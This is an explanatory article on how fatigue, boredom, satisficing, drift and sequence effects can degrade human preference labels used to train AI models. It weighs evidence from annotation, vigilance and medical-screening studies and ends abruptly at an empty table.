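# Annotator fatigue, work limits and onboarding in human feedback collection for AI training

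## How preference labels are collected and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. An annotator, someone a company pays or recruits to make these judgments, reads two responses to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, and many thousands of them shape how a chatbot answers. Annotators work under rules that can set how many tasks they do in a day, how long each task may take, what training and tests they complete first, and when they may skip a task.

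The rules matter because a preference label doesn't show how the annotator reached it. The label looks the same whether the annotator read both responses twice or glanced at the opening lines at the end of a long shift.

### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether bread keeps fresh longer in the fridge. The model writes two responses. Response A is short and correctly says that bread goes stale faster in the cold. Response B is longer, neatly formatted in bullet points, and wrong. An annotator picks A.

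Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process after annotators make their choices into steps. If several annotators judged the same pair of responses, the designers first combine their choices, for instance by majority vote. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score any response in a way that fits the annotators' choices. Last, they adjust the chatbot, called the policy at this stage, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the labels just as much.

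Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

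P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to bring these predictions closer to the actual labels. In this example, a label for A widens the gap slightly, while a label for B pushes the scores the other way almost three times as strongly, even if the annotator chose carelessly. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 when the label is for A and 0.73 when it is for B.

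Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer a response, but much of that detail is lost before training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families and found that the early projects mostly reduced their labels to a winner and a loser. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, because its training required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger.

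### One annotator's path through a project

AI laboratories usually leave the recruitment of annotators to others. In the 2022 projects that Chalkidis describes, OpenAI and Anthropic hired through freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and through the data company Scale AI. Google contracts work on its Gemini models to GlobalLogic, which turned to its own subcontractors to keep up with the pace of hiring, according to a WIRED investigation recounted in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). New recruits may know little about the job. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report in which a recruiter approaches Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, about a vaguely titled writing job. The Nation (2025) reports that Sawyer was working on a project that trains Google's AI to filter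 out hateful and violent material.

*Onboarding* is the screening, training and qualification tests between recruitment and the first label that counts. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened candidates partly by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own. Onboarding often uses calibration items, which are judged by many annotators or have already been judged by the researchers, to reveal differences in standards early. Calibration can continue after paid work begins. In the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the laboratory expects to discard more of those early labels than of the later ones.

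A *throughput cap* is an upper limit on the tasks or hours that one annotator may do in a session, a day or a whole project. A daily cap limits how long someone works without a proper rest, while a project cap limits how much of the dataset reflects one person's taste, even if that person is well rested.

Each task may have a *time budget*, which is a maximum, minimum or target time for completing it. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg reporting that annotators who checked answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. A minimum time is meant to stop annotators from clicking straight through.

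The *skip rule* determines when annotators may or must leave a task unjudged, for example because it involves tax law or code in a language they cannot read. Google at one time instructed Gemini annotators to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority, citing a TechCrunch report. Skipping differs from declaring a tie, which is a judgment that the two responses are about equally good. Not every project allows ties. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale, which forces the annotator to favor one response.

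Several parties share responsibility for this process. The laboratory and the vendor agree on the written instructions, and the vendor or subcontractor that employs the annotators manages their working day. On an open platform such as Prolific, the researchers who post a study choose its length and pay within the platform's terms. This division affects who is held responsible when something goes wrong. A Google spokesperson, for example, told WIRED that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for their employees' working conditions. The division also leads to unequal pay within a project. According to one annotator's account in Goreja, GlobalLogic's direct hires with specialist backgrounds earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontracted colleagues doing the same work earned $18 to $22.

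These are hourly wages. Annotators paid by the hour gain nothing by hurrying, so the employer has a reason to set a time target. Pay per task gives annotators their own reason to hurry. At $1 per comparison, they earn $12 an hour if each task takes five minutes and $30 if it takes two. They may earn nothing for a skipped task, however long they spent reading it, which gives them a reason to guess. Many studies fall between hourly and per-task pay. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited people on Prolific to compare responses to their own ChatGPT queries, in a task of roughly 30 minutes at $14 an hour. If the fee for such a session is a fixed $7, anyone who finishes in 20 minutes has earned $21 an hour.

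### What each measure of quality can miss

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) set four requirements for a labelling process in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. It should be stable, so that similar items get similar labels from start to finish. It should also be reproducible by different annotators using the same guidelines, accurate according to those guidelines, and free of systematic errors. The paper lists fatigue as a cause of instability, along with distraction, changes to the guidelines and learning through practice. Nobody can directly observe whether the labels capture what the project intends them to, so projects use proxies.

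The simplest proxy is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. Two annotators who flipped coins would agree on half of all pairs, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators agree on 85% of pairs and each picks A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If they still agree on 85% of pairs, but the stronger model's response is always in position A and both pick it 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewing annotations agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly every item belonged to the class "correct". Shuffling the order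 of the two responses mostly prevents this problem for plain preference labels, because it keeps A and B about equally common. The problem remains for extra labels that apply to few responses, such as "unsafe".

Neither figure measures correctness, since two annotators who both choose the long, tidy, wrong answer about bread agree perfectly. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of a response among the known influences on preferences, and annotators tend to share these biases. If tiredness pushed everyone toward the same shortcut, agreement could rise while the labels got worse.

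Comparing annotators with an outside standard avoids that problem, provided the standard is sound. Researchers can judge a sample of the same items and compute their agreement with each annotator, or they can mix in gold items, which have a known answer. That answer may only be the most popular one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in which annotators attached labels to quotations, took its test questions from items on which nearly all of a group of 15 or more annotators had already agreed, which favoured easy questions. Passing such a test shows that an annotator has understood the task and is paying attention. It doesn't show how well they judge two responses of nearly equal merit, and such pairs account for most of the difficulty in preference work.

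Researchers can measure an annotator's self-consistency without an answer key by showing the same pair again later and counting how often the choice is the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. If each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability p each time, two reports match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the annotator's own settled view. This estimate comes from a small sample and leaves aside real changes of mind and second answers that were ties. Annotators can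 be inconsistent without being tired, so a study of fatigue needs repeats from rested annotators as a baseline.

High self-consistency does not show that an annotator's labels are accurate. An annotator who always picks the longer response will give the same labels every time, and so will one who always picks the left-hand response, unless the researchers reverse the order the second time. AI judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and an AI annotator scored the sections of 50 research papers twice. The AI named the same top section 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the people. The paper warns that this higher consistency does not make the AI's judgments more accurate.

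Low agreement between annotators doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did poor work. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure akin to kappa, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet when they rated pairs again in reversed order, every annotator stayed within one point of their earlier rating. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but the result fits annotators who consistently apply different standards better than annotators who have stopped reading.

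Whether such differences count as errors depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to new cases, in which case a departure from the designers' answer is a mistake. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, where agreement is reassuring, or about what a community thinks, where a 60–40 split is the finding. Or they may act as representatives with some authority to decide how the system behaves, in which case there is no outside answer to check theirs against. Dropping annotators who disagree with the majority will raise reported agreement in all three cases, but in the last two it may remove people whose views the project set out to collect.

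### What human labels are for now, and what laboratories disclose

AI systems now supply much of the feedback that annotators once gave. Chalkidis finds that by the time of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, most of the data for this stage of training came from models. People still do part of the work. Anthropic's document for Claude 3 lists tasks its data workers do, including choosing preferred outputs, grading outputs against criteria and probing for safety weaknesses, and its document for Claude 4 has a similar passage. Lambert adds that people also write prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do, and says the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

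Researchers also use human labels to evaluate AI judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to users' stored memories correctly predicted their choices only 59.6% of the time, and it favoured personalised responses far more often than the users did. At least for questions of personal taste, the judge was a poor substitute for human labels.

Laboratories publish very little about the conditions under which people produce these labels. According to Chalkidis, most of the available detail comes from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published in 2022 and 2023. Later documents contain less and less information about who the annotators are or how they are trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. One item covers the instructions given to people who create data, and another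 covers their pay, location and labour protections. Neither definition names throughput caps, time budgets or skip rules. These two items are among 34 about the resources behind a model, on which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points. IBM earned all 34, so companies can choose to disclose this information.

Users can also supply preference labels when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the usage data that goes into training as "Not disclosed".

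Outsiders learn about shifts and timers mainly from annotators who talk to reporters. For example, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) covers contractors at Uber's AI training arm. Such accounts can establish that annotators work long hours, but not how those hours affected the labels, because the companies don't release the labels.

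## What annotator fatigue is and how to tell it from other causes of decline

Fatigue is a temporary fall in performance that comes from continued work and goes away with rest. An annotator whose labels get worse late in a shift may be tired or bored, may have found a shortcut that passes the checks, or may have gradually changed their view of what makes a good response. A break helps a tired annotator but doesn't correct a shortcut or a changed view, and retraining doesn't relieve fatigue.

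### Feeling tired and performing worse

Researchers measure mental fatigue either by asking people how tired they feel or by testing how well they perform, and the two methods can give different results. *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue* notes that in the right circumstances people keep performing fairly well even when they feel very tired. An annotator's complaint of exhaustion is therefore weak evidence that their labels have got worse, though it is good evidence about their working conditions.

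Performance is also hard to interpret. A typical experiment compares the first and second halves of a 30-minute mental test. *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* points out that if performance has dropped, researchers usually assume the test induced fatigue. Under that assumption, any decline counts as fatigue, whatever caused it.

Recovery after rest gives an independent check for fatigue, provided the rest is long enough. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* describes an experiment by Jacquet and colleagues in which participants did a demanding memory task for 32 minutes. Their performance on a pointing task and their brain activity suggested they remained fatigued for 20 minutes afterwards. A team that compares labels from just before and just after a five-minute break might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that its annotators weren't tired.

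### Other reasons why labels change

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare and important. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of declining vigilance to Norman Mackworth, who in 1943 set out to learn why British Air Force radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

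Most preference work differs from this, because every pair calls for a decision. It is more similar when an annotator has to flag the one unsafe response among hundreds of harmless ones, or spot a single wrong date in long answers that are otherwise correct. In such work, annotators might start missing rare problems early on while still making ordinary comparisons well.

An annotator can also flag fewer problems without getting any worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgments, measures the ability to see them as sensitivity:

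d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of unsafe responses that the annotator flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe ones flagged by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an annotator at first flags 90% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Three hours later, the figures are 76% and 3%. The annotator now misses more than twice as many unsafe responses, yet d′ is still about 2.6. The annotator's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before flagging a response, has become stricter. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to about 2.0, a real loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, recent experiments link the decline more consistently to a stricter criterion and lapses of attention than to lost sensitivity.

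Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that explaining why vigilance declines is still a central problem after more than 75 years of research. Some theories hold that monitoring uses up limited mental resources, and others that monotony causes boredom, which lets attention wander. More demanding work should speed up the decline if resources run out, but slow it down if boredom is the cause. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments that support each side.

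Boredom and fatigue often occur together. *Fatigue and Human Performance* describes an experiment by O'Keefe and colleagues in which participants did either a 90-minute attention test or a difficult 16-minute memory task. Both left people feeling mentally tired, but the long test made them sleepier and reduced their motivation more. An annotation project can roughly distinguish boredom from fatigue by switching people to a different kind of task. Bored annotators should improve almost at once, while tired ones should still need a rest.

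Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to be accepted instead of the best answer one could give. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, borrow the idea from survey research, where people satisfice more as a questionnaire gets longer. In preference work, an annotator might read only the opening lines of both responses and pick the longer one. Survey researchers also describe speeding, which is answering unreasonably fast, and straightlining, which is choosing the same option whatever the item. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, calls both underexplored in annotation. Satisficing comes from a lack of effort, not ability, so it can begin with the first task of the day and continue after a good night's sleep. Better pay or a stricter check might end it. It overlaps with fatigue because a tired annotator has more reason to take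 shortcuts.

Drift is a lasting shift in the standard an annotator applies. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning*, a study in which undergraduates and experts scored stories by hand, distinguishes it from fatigue. Scorers drift when they come to understand a concept differently and grow more lenient or severe, whereas tiredness makes them lose focus and make mistakes. Research on testing often treats drift as a change in severity, as in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. That idea doesn't transfer directly to preference labels, because an annotator who becomes harsher about everything marks down both responses and still prefers the same one. Drift in a comparison has to be a change in which qualities the annotator gives more weight, such as when someone who used to reward correct answers starts rewarding tidy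 formatting.

Drift has a direction, which helps to distinguish it from ordinary inconsistency. If most of the choices that changed in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had moved toward the longer response, that would suggest drift, whereas changes in both directions would suggest noise. But direction alone doesn't prove drift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two preference datasets went mostly in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to many people having no settled opinion on the questions and forming one on the spot, rather than to long hours.

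The cleanest way to detect a change in the annotator is to show the same item early and late. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports such a test with examiners who scored medical students on clinical tasks. Filmed performances received scores about 6% lower when shown late in the sequence than when shown early, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Because the performances were filmed, the change must have been in the examiners. Simple trends in the ordinary exam scores had not been significant. Fatigue and stricter standards explain the result equally well, and only another round of scoring after a rest could distinguish them.

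Annotators get faster with practice, which can look like carelessness. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and paid online annotators judged whether social network profiles were fake. The experts sped up and stayed just as accurate, while the paid annotators tended to become less accurate. Each person saw the profiles in a separate random order, so harder profiles at the end cannot explain the decline. The researchers attribute it to fatigue and boredom, but satisficing (doing just enough to get by) would also fit, since paid annotators earn more by finishing sooner.

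Distress depends more on what annotators read than on how long they work. An annotator judging a series of conversations about self-harm may start to judge them differently after only 20 minutes, and the effect may outlast the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking.

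The table gives the pattern one would expect from each cause acting alone. In practice several may act at once.

| Cause | Accuracy | Speed | Runs of one label | After rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls during a session | Slower, or faster if the annotator stops checking | Longer if the annotator falls back on a default | Recovers, given enough time |
| Vigilance loss and boredom | Annotators miss rare problems, with the steepest fall early on | Slower and more variable | Longer runs of "no problem" | Recovers at least partly; a change of task also helps |
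| Satisficing | Settles at whatever level the checks accept | Faster | Long runs or regular patterns | No recovery until pay or checks change |
| Drift | Moves away from the original standard in one direction | No change | Longer only if the new standard favours one label | No recovery without retraining |
| Practice | Rises, then levels off | Faster | No change | The gains remain |
| Distress | Changes most on or after upsetting items | Could go either way | No clear prediction | May take longer than a normal break |

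### Nine million annotations with almost no decline

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found hardly any sign of fatigue in the largest analysis of long-term annotation, *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, which covered about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Annotators described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The work lasted three to nine months, and the busiest 1% of those writing descriptions each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

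Hata and colleagues focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks and compared the start and end of their time on the project.

| Task | Annotators | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per person, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

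Average accuracy barely changed, although individual checkers' scores rose or fell by about three points. The time they took per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Stable accuracy with rising speed would be expected from practice.

Annotators' wording became slightly less varied. The share of two-word sequences that they didn't repeat from one task to the next fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions and answers. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers as satisficers because their wording had become so repetitive. These people wrote generic sentences that were true of almost any image, so the accuracy measure missed the problem. A preference project could miss a similar habit if its gold items are easy enough to pass without reading closely.

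The study provides limited evidence about preference work. Its annotators could stop whenever they felt tired, which employees on a fixed shift can't do so easily, and the analysis covers those who chose to stay for at least 100 tasks. The tasks were also short and mostly easy. A description task took about four minutes, with two and a half hours allowed, and accuracy started close to the maximum. Deciding whether a caption fits a picture takes far less concentration than finding the flaw in one of two long answers.

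Hata and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of three annotators. For the checking task, the majority apparently included the annotator's own vote, in which case three people tossing coins would each score 75% on average. A decline that affected everyone could also make the majority less accurate. Still, the standard held up well for these tasks when they tested it. Their own judgments matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and fresh annotators gave the same verdict on 99.3% of 15,000 items six months later. Preference labels rarely have such a dependable standard.

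The study's most important limit is how it measured time. Hata and colleagues expressed each person's progress as a percentage of their total work on the project, which reveals a decline over weeks but can hide one that happens every day. Suppose an annotator's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% during each two-hour session and recovers overnight. The median description writer in the analysis worked for about 23 hours, or roughly 12 such sessions. Any tenth of that time would include both fresh and tired work and average about 90% accuracy, so the line would be flat. The study is good evidence against a build-up of fatigue over weeks of voluntary work, but it can't rule out fatigue within a session.

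Pooling data from different people can hide a decline within sessions too. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, people who write many answers in one session tend to write better ones. Answers from late in a session therefore come more often from strong contributors, which masks any deterioration. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) cites this as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production* (2017) compared only sessions of equal length and found that the chance of an answer being accepted fell by about 10% between the first answer and the last.

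Singer, Ferrara and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit*, found a similar pattern in 55 million comments, which became shorter, simpler and lower rated as sessions went on. *Individual performance in team-based online games* found that players' win rate also dropped, by more than 10% between the first and last matches of sessions with at least three matches.

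These declines may exaggerate the effect of fatigue. People choose when to stop, and if players tend to quit after a defeat, the last match of a session will look worse even if they aren't tired. Shuffling the data, a check used in the Stack Exchange and gaming studies, removed the decline. This shows that the order matters, but shuffling would also remove a pattern caused by quitting after a bad result. An employer can avoid this problem by fixing the session length, so that annotators' results don't affect when they stop.

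Comparing annotators by how many tasks they complete has the same weakness as pooling. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), annotators who completed more tasks were very slightly more accurate, and the number of tasks explained under 3% of the differences in accuracy. This result can't show whether any of them got worse, because better annotators may have stayed longer.

### Three students and seven batches of tweets

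Unlike Hata and colleagues, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found a decline, in a much smaller project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, they asked three students, all native speakers, to label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students trained on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked through seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent by a common convention and does not show the decline.

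The main evidence for fatigue is that the students gave the same label to longer runs of tweets. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was consistent for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

Chance accounts for much of the length of these runs. If labels follow one another at random, the expected run length is:

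average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. If the mix in the late batches had shifted to 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average would rise to about 1.8 even if annotators were just as attentive. Longer runs are therefore a reason to look more closely, but they show autopilot only if they remain after adjusting for how common each label is.

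Hurried work seems unlikely to have caused the drop in agreement, and the students seem to have become faster through practice. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine in the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, while agreement was steady, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off. The students had also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

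Fatigue from the labelling itself is a poor explanation. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes. The last batch had the lowest agreement, but the students spread it over a month, from 24 April to 24 May, which left plenty of time to recover. They may have been tired for other reasons. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the university's quarter, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Exam-season tiredness or loss of interest would fit the timing, but nobody measured either.

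The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within one minute, 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with a gap of more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend having everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

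This recommendation may be sensible, but the link isn't yet evidence that the gap causes disagreement. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so anything that got worse during the project would produce the same pattern. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate the effect of the gap from that of other changes during the project. It is also unclear why a gap should matter to people who work alone. If one student's standard had drifted, that student would disagree with the others however soon they labelled the same tweet. A gap should matter only if something affects all the students at once, such as the news, a shared change of standard, or a conversation.

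The students couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have been sitting together and talking. Three people can label hundreds of tweets within a minute of one another only by going through the list in step. If they were talking, the 0.98 agreement would overstate how well they agreed independently, and part of the later decline would come from their no longer doing so.

Drift in the students' labelling standards has not been tested. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448 cases, against 420 between positive and neutral), and a change in where students drew that line could have added to them. Abdulmumin and colleagues report that this confusion grew in the later batches, but they also attribute the late decline to a broad increase in disagreement across all pairs of labels, which fits drift less well. Mixing some tweets from the first batch into the last would have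 tested for drift. Students whose standards had drifted would have changed their own earlier labels mostly in one direction, while tired or distracted students would have changed them in both. On the existing evidence, exam-season scheduling and waning engagement are more likely causes than time spent labelling.

### Effects of position and sequence

The order in which items appear can also change labels during a session. Beck and colleagues tested this with 908 people from Prolific, each of whom judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly divided 3,000 tweets into 60 batches and put each batch in random order. Fifteen people labelled each batch, three in each of five versions of the screen layout. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to receive a hate speech label, and about 4.5 points less likely to receive an offensive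 language label.

Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, partly because the decline didn't vary across the five layouts as it would if earlier tweets had influenced how annotators labeled later ones. The rates would also fall if annotators became stricter about applying a label. The experiment had no correct answers, so it couldn't measure sensitivity or show whether the later labels were worse.

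The effect is less certain than it looks, because all 15 people saw the tweets in a given batch in the same order. Only 60 different tweets appeared last, and these could have been milder by chance. The reported standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent, although labels of the same tweet tend to agree. If the correlation between two people's labels of a tweet were 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The effect on offensive language would then still be distinguishable from zero, but the effect on hate speech would not. Beck and colleagues name the fixed order as a limitation and say that a failure of the randomisation could also have caused the decline.

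In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether the previous item influences how an annotator labels the current one. They predicted each label from the expert answer and the same annotator's previous label. If annotators judge each item independently, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

In two tasks with two possible answers, annotators tended to switch answers from one item to the next. One task asked which of two events had happened first. Among annotators who were right at least 60% of the time, choosing one answer lowered the odds of choosing it again on the next item by about 43%, with the expert answer held constant. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people who expect an even mix of answers feel that the other one is due. Another is contrast, in which an item looks different because of the one before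 it.

When annotators scored translations on a 100-point scale, the influence went the other way. A good translation raised the score of the next one and a poor translation lowered it, a pattern called assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* also reports assimilation among essay markers. For reliable annotators in the translation task, the effect of the previous score was small and shrank from 0.044 in the first third of the 100 items to 0.015 in the last. Fatigue would be expected to have the opposite effect, and Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still getting used to the scale at the start. Among annotators who had failed the quality checks, the effect was much stronger and did not shrink.

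Averaging over more annotators did not remove this bias. With one annotator, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one, and with 15 annotators the difference was still 0.12. The annotators had all seen the translations in the same order, so they shared the bias. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into noise that averaging can reduce. Separate orders would also have let Beck and colleagues compare the same tweet in early and late positions.

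Rating a single response, such as giving it a safety score, closely resembles the tasks in these experiments. Assimilation may affect comparisons less, because a good previous item would tend to raise the annotator's opinion of both responses. The habit of switching could carry over to comparisons more directly, since an annotator who has just chosen the left-hand response several times may feel that the right-hand one is due. This would shorten runs of the same choice, so it could hide the longer runs that straightlining produces.

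### The rater state shift hypothesis

Shared working conditions might bias a group of annotators just as a shared order does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing conditions systematically changes what annotators prefer. They call this change in the annotator a rater state shift, and call it a rater state confound if it affects the recorded label. They guess that annotators under strain come to favour responses that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally and delay practical advice.

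They describe the effect on the labels with a simple mixture:

observed preference = normal preference + f × δ

Here f is the share of labels that annotators give under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability of choosing the more validating response. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points, the more validating response wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this three-point increase. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured f or δ in preference work.

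The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
- The resulting style in trained models is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
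- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection when a user is in distress.
- On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean toward support.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, while the others concern the behaviour of finished models, which has many possible causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may make its chatbot warm on purpose, and that system prompts or later training can change its emotional style. Their planned pilot study compares three stages in the training of one open model, Tulu 3. It can test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether strained annotators caused that style, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings.

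A direct test needs records of which annotator judged which prompts, and when. The hypothesis would gain support if annotators' choices shifted within sessions as the share of distressing prompts rose, after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and would lose support if they stayed stable. The same records would help separate distress from ordinary fatigue, which should increase with hours worked even when every prompt is harmless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets often include timestamps, less reliably include annotator identities, and hardly ever record breaks, workload or what a person had read earlier.

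## Limits on tasks per session and per day

The simplest protection against fatigue is to stop people before they get tired, which is what a throughput cap is meant to do. The case for a cap rests on four premises:

1. Accuracy falls as people keep working.
2. The fall begins at a volume that people would otherwise go past.
3. People don't stop in time by themselves.
4. Fresher people can supply the labels that the cap removes.

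A cap on tasks per session or per day can improve accuracy only if accuracy would otherwise fall while annotators are still working. It also leaves the project with less data unless someone replaces the missing labels. Preference projects have produced almost no evidence on these effects. The best evidence comes from professionals who read medical images or score exams, because their employers record every judgment and often learn later which judgments were correct.

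### Two hours of reading mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will be least attentive to the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether it would help to have the second specialist read the batch in reverse. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same or reverse order, in a trial with 360 specialists and 1,194,147 women.

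Reversing the order made almost no difference. The two specialists detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. They recalled 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48%. The trial provides little evidence about long hours, though, because a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes.

Many specialists read several batches in a row, so the trial's records also cover longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed specialists as they read up to 200 women's cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. This took most of them more than two hours.

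| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
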